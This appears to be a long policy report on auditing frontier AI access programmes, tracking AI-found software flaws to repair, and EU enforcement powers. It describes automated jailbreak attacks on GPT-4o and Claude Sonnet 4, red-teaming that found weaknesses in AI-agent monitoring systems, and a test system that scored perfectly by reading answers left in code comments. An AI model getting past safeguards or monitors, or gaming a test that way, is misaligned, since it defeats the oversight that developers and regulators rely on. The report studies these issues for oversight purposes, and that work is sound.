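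The tests also have to differ from one another. Anthropic's filters stopped all 50 attacks on Claude Opus 5.5 by a user outside the programme. If the attacks were independent, the result would rule out a failure rate above about 6% with the same confidence. But Anthropic made five attempts at each of ten scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario always end the same way, there are only ten independent results, which rule out only a failure rate above about 26%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and an auditor could narrow it down by testing more scenarios instead of repeating the same ones.

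A skilled tester can quickly find weaknesses in a monitoring system. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found several. Both systems monitor AI agents rather than members of an access programme, but an auditor could use the same approach on members' accounts.

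The auditor should report on each claim separately, because an overall pass could let good login security hide poor monitoring. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not soften the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public might get a summary or redacted version.

Someone then has to check the repairs. Each finding needs a named person, a deadline and a second test. The second test should use variants of the original attack, because a company can block one wording without fixing the fault behind it. Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, as might happen when a company replaces a filter.

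### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify more confidence in a company's claims than others, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which depend largely on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies between the two.

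| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Findings about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company says |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Findings about systems and company practices, but probably not deliberate deception |
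| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors across the company, and some protection against deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important |

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January, it projected that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026 if people invested in common methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. It described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

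At every level, the paper calls for auditors to consider the whole company. Otherwise an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the overall risk, which the paper calls an abstraction error. In an access programme, an auditor might confirm that the filters on the public model, Fable 5, are sound but never examine Mythos 5, the model members use. Or the auditor might test Mythos 5 shortly before the company relaxes a filter for one tier.

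Level 2 looks like the right minimum for an access programme. An auditor could finish a level 1 audit in a few weeks without meeting anyone who reviews members' accounts, whereas level 2 includes incident records and interviews across departments. Neither level would reliably catch a company that lied. A regulator can make lying riskier, because a company can face a penalty for misleading it, while misleading a private auditor may only mean losing that auditor.

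Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that leaving the work to private auditors avoids giving any one institution too much power over AI. But they think a purely private system would be inadequate, so governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

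The paper's argument about expertise applies better to some governments than others. It credits British and American government testers with finding problems that developers fixed before release. A country with a strong public evaluator could do more of the technical work itself and use private auditors for the rest.

### Cost, independence and missing standards

Thorough audits are expensive, and the paper accepts that some of the cost will never go away. It proposes matching the level of audit to the risk and automating where possible. It also argues for wide participation, because if only the more responsible companies volunteer, they will pay for audits while their competitors save the money. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the fees are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The usage credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing would pay for a great deal of auditing. It is harder to find time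 from engineers who can explain the systems and auditors who can understand them.

Auditor independence is a more difficult problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few frontier developers, so almost any specialist auditor would be in that position. The paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay for its own audit. The proposed measures would make conflicts of interest easier to see and somewhat weaker, but disclosure doesn't make an auditor less financially dependent on its largest client.

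The lack of settled standards is perhaps the strongest objection to starting audits now. The paper concedes that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. In the meantime, it proposes that auditors use companies' own policies, existing rules and the best industry practice, which already cover much of what it recommends examining. Auditors could then catch a company breaking its own rules, but could not decide whether the rules are any good. The paper also notes that the public tends to think a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. The report of an early audit of an access programme should therefore state clearly which questions had no agreed standard.

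### What a test score measures

Even an independent auditor with good access can draw the wrong conclusion from a test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen and reports an experiment on each.

The first experiment tested the safeguards of two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers attacked them with a group of five smaller ones, which shared a memory of what had worked and improved their attacks over 15 rounds. Each target faced 225 attacks. Another AI model scored the answers, and one of the researchers then read every answer it had counted as a successful attack.

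| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks according to the AI judge | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Answers with usable harmful content according to the researcher | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0%) |

About three quarters of the successes the judge reported against GPT-4o were real, but none of those against Claude were. The judge had often mistaken Claude's carefully structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected every model scoring above 30% would have rejected both and missed this difference.

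The zero is less certain because only one person read the answers and didn't record each decision. Two automated graders scored every answer using a published method, and rated 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers harmful, compared with 44.0% and 42.7% of GPT-4o's. Claude's rate was lower with both graders, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as harmful. Both models were out of date by the middle of 2026, so the result is a useful warning about AI judges but provides little evidence about current safeguards. An auditor who relies on such a judge should have at least two people independently read a sample of the answers.

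The second experiment tested ability. The researchers wrote a small program with nine deliberate flaws and searched it with a system built around a model of 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The system also used conventional tools, including pattern searches and test inputs that the researchers had written by hand. It found all nine flaws. Without those additions, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws. Crediting the model with all nine would have overstated its ability, because ordinary software did almost all of the work.

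The researchers had refined the system on these same nine flaws over five versions, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs. They also never tried a larger model, which might have needed less help. But they cite a separate study in which changing only the tools around a model moved its success rate on 89 computing tasks between about 20% and 80%, so the tools can matter a lot for strong models too. One early version of their own system got a perfect score because it had read the answers in the program's comments, so an auditor has good reason to inspect the code that runs a test as well as the results.

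A company's report of what its model can do reflects what its own staff achieved with their own tools, and someone with better tools may achieve more. Riegler and colleagues therefore want developers to publish such results as a lower bound and to describe the test conditions. This matters more in an access programme, because its members are security experts who build their own tools. An auditor should test the model with the kind of tools members use and report separately how much the tools contributed.

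Claims about safeguards also need a baseline. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale that rates methods of getting past a model's safeguards from 0 to 4. A method scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time. Riegler and colleagues note that this is close to their own approach, but that nobody has settled who should control the scale. At present, Anthropic and its partners are writing the scale that others may use to judge Anthropic's safeguards. An auditor could use it, but a public body should have a say in what counts as an equivalent result.

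The paper also argues that whoever builds the system around a model should have a duty to assess what the combination can do, which the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Adding tools uses none, so it doesn't trigger those duties. Until that changes, the company could require members to report the systems they build, and an auditor could check whether anyone reads the reports.

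### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, on terms that have varied considerably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

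METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included training measurements, computing records and scores for unreleased models. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to run those models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

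The study found that Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up from AI differed. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

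The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a company crosses it when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, concluded without having seen the redacted evidence that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold by November.

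On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed to this, but Anthropic had already told investors that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's criticism had some effect on an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

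Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say where Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

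Despite the redactions, METR published a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own. That is good evidence that METR could disagree in public, but it doesn't show that the redacted evidence supports METR's estimate. Heavy redaction can also be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. For the November study, the obvious remedy is to let a public body read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand it.

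The findings also took a long time to appear. The August report described the company's models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's review came out 113 days later. A similar delay in an access programme could let a dangerous member keep an account for months, so an auditor should be able to warn the company and the regulator about urgent problems before finishing the report.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising METR access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, although Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk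 analysis. That improves on the terms of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

The critic SE Gyges doubts that any such arrangement can hold Anthropic to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

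Gyges wrote this in September. METR disagreed with Anthropic in November, which counts against the charge that it is too close to the company. The point about authority still holds. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

### Who hires, pays and accredits the auditor

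Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet these criteria fairly well. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But its dependence on Anthropic's permission may influence it just as much. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services to other companies. Before relying on Accenture's findings, a regulator should ask how much of that business involves Anthropic's products.

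| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's funders; Anthropic provides free use of its models | No public body |
| Financial audit of a listed American company | A committee of the company's directors | The company | The PCAOB |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, under standard terms | Open; the authors want alternatives to payment by the company | An accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" |
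| Experts appointed under the EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If every developer paid a levy into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors, the companies would still bear the cost, but an auditor couldn't win its next contract by being lenient. The public body could also rotate auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they examine. However, an official could assign a hostile auditor to a company that had fallen out with the government, so the assignments would have to follow published rules.

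Accreditation should cover an auditor's security as well as its skill, since an auditor with deep access is an attractive target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Accreditation should also address conflicts of interest. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which is short of specialists. If the Office asked METR to help investigate Anthropic, METR would be investigating a company whose cooperation it needs for its other work.

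A public body that leaves the work to private auditors still has several jobs. It has to decide which claims every audit must cover, or companies will choose the ones they expect to pass. It has to read the full report, including whatever the company removed from the public version, and judge whether each removal was justified. It should also repeat a few of the auditor's tests, chosen without warning, because a report can look thorough even when the work behind it was poor. It also has to settle disputes over access. When Anthropic refuses METR a document, METR can do little more than tell its readers, whereas an auditor working for a regulator could ask the regulator to demand the document.

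## Following reported software flaws through to repair

A company could pass an audit of its vetting and safeguards while most of the flaws its model had found stayed unrepaired. To detect this, a public body has to follow individual flaws from discovery until users install a repair. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to follow flaws part of the way. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German AI site, points out that outsiders see very little of what Anthropic's partners find and fix in their own products.

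### From a finding to an installed repair

One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake banking site would look genuine. wolfSSL had a repair by 22 May, according to Anthropic, but it protects a device only after the maker includes it in an update and the owner installs that update.

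A candidate is anything the model flags as a possible flaw. In its open-source scans, Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report if the flaw is real. Anthropic reports others directly, without that check. The software's maintainers receive both kinds of report privately and write a repair if they agree. Anthropic's policy is to publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner.

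| Stage | How a public body can help | Danger of early knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Tell participants which code others are already scanning | The finder can attack before anyone else can defend |
| Confirmation | Pay for analysts to check findings and merge duplicates | The exploit written as proof could leak |
| Private report | Find the right contacts when many products share the code | Every extra recipient could leak or use the flaw |
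| Repair | Fund maintainers or help them write the patch | Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw |
| Publication | Say which repairs are urgent, and for whom | Attackers learn of the flaw before most users are safe |
| Installation | Help hospitals and utilities to update or find another protection | Attackers can pick out those who haven't updated |

More people learn of a flaw at each stage, while users stay exposed until the last one. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's estimate that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. A public body can be especially useful when nobody knows which products contain the faulty code. In 2021 attackers exploited Log4j, an open-source logging tool inside many commercial products. CISA and the industry needed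 months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company commits itself to a finding without revealing it. Anthropic runs the details through a formula that produces a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and publishes the hash in a ledger. Once the disclosure period ends, it releases the details, and anyone can run them through the same formula to check that they produce the same hash. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real. It also doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, since the dates come from the company's own records. A public body could keep its own dated copy of each batch of hashes, which would prove that the entries existed by that date and would be useless to anyone who stole it.

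### What the published counts measure

The best-known figures for Glasswing cover different software and different stages of the path.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws found by about 50 partners |
| 6,202 | 22 May | Candidates in over 1,000 open-source projects that the model itself rated high or critical, out of 23,019 in total |
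| 1,752 | 22 May | The part of the 6,202 that people had assessed |
| 37,966 | 2 November | All candidates from the open-source scans, most of them unchecked |
| 5,087 | 2 November | Findings reported to 680 open-source projects |
| 629 | 2 November | Reported findings for which maintainers had released a repair |
| 217 | 2 November | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger |
| 4,866 | 2 November | Ledger entries reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed |

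The figures of 217 and 4,866 come from a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported them and described the entries as validated. But according to Anthropic's scan dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), 3,225 of the findings the company had reported went to maintainers without an outside check.

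Adding the 10,000 to the 6,202 would mix flaws that partners said they had found with candidates, most of which nobody had checked. By May, people had assessed 1,752 of the candidates, of which 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. From this, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws among the 6,202, which holds only if the assessed candidates were typical of the rest. The November figure of 37,966 includes the earlier candidates, so adding the 6,202 to it would count them twice.

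A single repair rate is also hard to calculate. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but the larger figure includes flaws that nobody has reported to maintainers, who therefore can't repair them. Dividing 629 by 5,087 gives 12%, but some of those reports were only days old and others described no real flaw. Neither calculation can include the partners' 10,000 flaws, because Anthropic hasn't published how many of them the partners repaired.

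A burst of new reports can sharply lower the share of flaws repaired, even if maintainers work as fast as before. If they repair 600 of 1,000 flaws within 90 days and the company then reports another 3,000 in a week, the share falls from 60% to 15%. Something similar happened between September and November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 4,613 new ledger entries in that period but only 15 more marked as fixed, which Garrity called damning. Yet Anthropic's own count of repaired flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. The ledger evidently lags behind the repairs, and an investigator would have to reconcile the two records before using either.

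New reports probably don't explain the whole backlog, though. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, according to its dashboard text as quoted by Openwall (2026), a security site. Even if all 629 repairs known in November were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them after more than five months. The true share could be higher, because some reports were duplicates or mistakes and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers release without announcing them. But it could be much lower, since many of the 629 repairs must have been for later reports.

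### The load on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow the pace of its reports. In October the company launched a scanner that projects can request, which leaves maintainers to check the results. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, say they received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 they had published by early November, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine to assess. Anthropic gives a much higher rate of valid findings, 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates. It also counts a real bug as valid when somebody has already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it. One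 project can't establish the error rate for unchecked reports, but a maintainer who agrees to receive them should expect a lot of sorting.

Severity ratings add to maintainers' work. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who trusted the model's ratings would have little idea which flaws to tackle first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so holding findings back for checking has a drawback too.

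Many reports duplicated Anthropic's other findings. The company removed them from its totals in November, but maintainers had already spent time on them. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project. It checks every finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it, and says that maintainers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings. The figure is self-reported and covers only 15 pieces of software, but it fits the view that public money is better spent on checking findings than on more scanning.

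### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Under the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is to coordinate who scans what, find and confirm flaws, and set priorities for repairs and their distribution. Companies take part voluntarily. According to Inside Privacy, the deadline passed in early July with no clearinghouse in place, and the administration announced one, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, using the government's existing powers and resources.

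Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long helped researchers and software makers handle flaws. Software sorts the reports, and the centre can then begin coordinated disclosure. Officials said the clearinghouse would also use AI models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes or the separate channels for reporting attacks. The firm also warned that a federal law shielding companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information was due to expire on 30 September, so participants might need contractual protection.

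A month after the launch, the government had said little about how Gold Eagle would work. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon centre lacked the money for enough analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. She added that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the clearinghouse, since private companies were already doing the work and Congress had given the public role to CISA. The Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had each started their own coordination schemes.

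Even the sceptics saw some possible benefits. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse would be valuable if it confirmed findings and merged duplicates before they reached maintainers. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and how to respond. It may know, for example, which industries foreign hackers are targeting. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that no central list can give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the right order for installing patches, because each depends on different systems. Gold Eagle could still warn all three that attackers have started using a flaw.

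### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

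Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. Reports go through a single platform run by ENISA. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source projects have the same duty to the extent that they take part in development.

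The duty does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited. TechTarget lists routine bugs and flaws repaired before exploitation among the exclusions, so most of what an access programme finds falls outside it. If a model finds a flaw in a European company's router and the AI company reports it privately, the router maker doesn't have to tell ENISA. If a customer later shows the maker that attackers are using the flaw, the maker has 24 hours to report it, even if it no longer supports the router. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows and doesn't require it to search its old products. An AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's product has no reporting duty under these rules, because they apply to the product's manufacturer.

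### One store of unrepaired flaws

A public body that collected reports of every unrepaired flaw could spot duplicates and warn everyone affected, but a single break-in could give an attacker all of them, what Moussouris calls the "bug jackpot". The AI company and the maintainers would also keep their own copies, so even a well-guarded central store would add to the risk of a leak.

Government systems are not especially safe places for such a store. Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that in November intruders got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Nothing suggests that they reached Gold Eagle, which receives its reports through Carnegie Mellon. A clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by recording only the product, severity, dates and progress of each repair, and leaving the exploit with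 the software maker. But an attacker with a capable model would know where to search from a product's name alone, so few people should see the list.

Intelligence agencies pose a different problem, because they use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign computers. The NSA does this and also protects American systems. Section 2(d) gives it a consulting role in Gold Eagle but neither permits nor forbids it to exploit the flaws companies report. A foreign software maker would therefore have good reason to hesitate before sending a report, even though the omission isn't evidence that the NSA exploits them. The government could address this concern by publishing a ban on offensive use, setting a short deadline for passing each report to the software's maker, and logging everyone who opens it.

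The EU's narrower duty carries less of this risk because manufacturers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. But this also means European authorities hear about most flaws too late to prevent the first attack. A sensible compromise is to send ordinary findings straight to maintainers and reserve central coordination for flaws that affect many products or have no obvious owner. This would spare public analysts thousands of minor reports, though someone would still have to recognise the important ones early.

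### Measures of better security

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, because a company can raise it by scanning more code or checking less carefully. Moussouris recommends measuring how many flaws get repaired, how long repairs take and how often bugs return, both before and after a programme starts. To measure how many get repaired, a regulator should take all the confirmed flaws reported in a given month and calculate the share that had been repaired 90 days later. Flaws reported after that month then can't change the result. The maintainers' severity ratings would show whether the more serious flaws were repaired first.

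Average repair times can also mislead, because they leave out slow repairs that aren't finished yet. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The median across all reported flaws, patched or not, avoids this problem, but nobody could calculate it until maintainers had patched half of them.

Anthropic's dashboard doesn't record whether users have installed the repairs. Companies whose products update automatically could report what share of users had the repaired version after 30 days. A cybersecurity agency could itself look for old versions of software that can be reached from the internet.

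Attack figures are harder to interpret, because a low number could mean either that the danger was oversold or that the programme worked and maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which Garrity took as a sign that the danger had been oversold. Mosk's study showed that the share of flaws exploited can also fall while the number of exploited flaws stays the same. A regulator should therefore count exploited flaws in the software a programme covers and compare them with those in similar software outside it.

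The regulator should also count the hours that maintainers spend on reports that lead to no repair, since a programme can improve one project while exhausting the people who run another. A fair comparison group may not be hard to find, because Anthropic can't check everything at once and some projects have to wait. If Anthropic chose at random which of several similar projects to scan first, and reported any serious flaw immediately, the regulator could use the projects still waiting to estimate how many attacks and repairs to expect without the programme.

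## Using information requests, orders and informal pressure

A regulator that finds careless vetting or weak monitoring in an access programme still has to get the company to fix it. In the EU, the AI Act gives the AI Office legal powers ranging from requesting documents to fining the company or having its model withdrawn. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to shut off two of Anthropic's models for 19 days. Officials in both places have also used informal pressure, such as public warnings and private requests, which requires no legal finding and leaves outsiders little to examine.

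### The AI Office's steps, from documents to fines

The mildest formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission can ask a company for the documents the Act already requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission doesn't have to show that it suspects a breach, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office could use such a request to obtain the instructions given to an access programme's vetting staff, a sample of refused applications and the log of suspended accounts.

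Testing the model requires a stronger reason. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can do this only if it lacks the information it needs to judge compliance or is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal the tests.

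Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request corrective measures from a company where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the company to meet its general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Although the article calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

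Read literally, these rules leave a gap for access programmes. The duty to reduce systemic risk, which covers vetting, is in Article 55, but the power to order compliance mentions only Articles 53 and 54. Suppose the AI Office learned from a company's files that reviewers had approved applicants without checking their identity. To order better checks, the obvious remedy, it would first need to evaluate the model under Article 92, even though testing the model would reveal nothing about the reviewers. The Office could instead fine the company for breaching Article 55 or ask it to restrict the model, but neither would directly require better checks. The best option is probably the "structured dialogue" that the Office may hold before requesting a measure. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

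The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. The timing of a fine also matters for a fast-growing company. If a hypothetical company's turnover rose from €4 billion in one year to €40 billion in the next, its maximum fine would be €120 million in the second year and €1.2 billion in the third. The same maximum applies to withholding documents, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure, so a company that blocks an investigation to hide a breach risks as large a fine as it would for the breach itself.

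A company also has substantial rights of defence. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

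The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach (a prima facie finding of infringement). This power is the AI Office's nearest equivalent to the American order of June. However, it appears in the procedural regulation and not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101. A company might therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted, and no court has ruled on this.

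### The first requests

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, senior Commission officials had said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 duties for companies with systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the requests showed the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser.

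Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, explained the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. An answer to the last question should describe how a company monitors the members of its access programme, but nobody has published the replies. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the security questions, but said some developers had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request had therefore not necessarily satisfied the Office. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about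 copyright.

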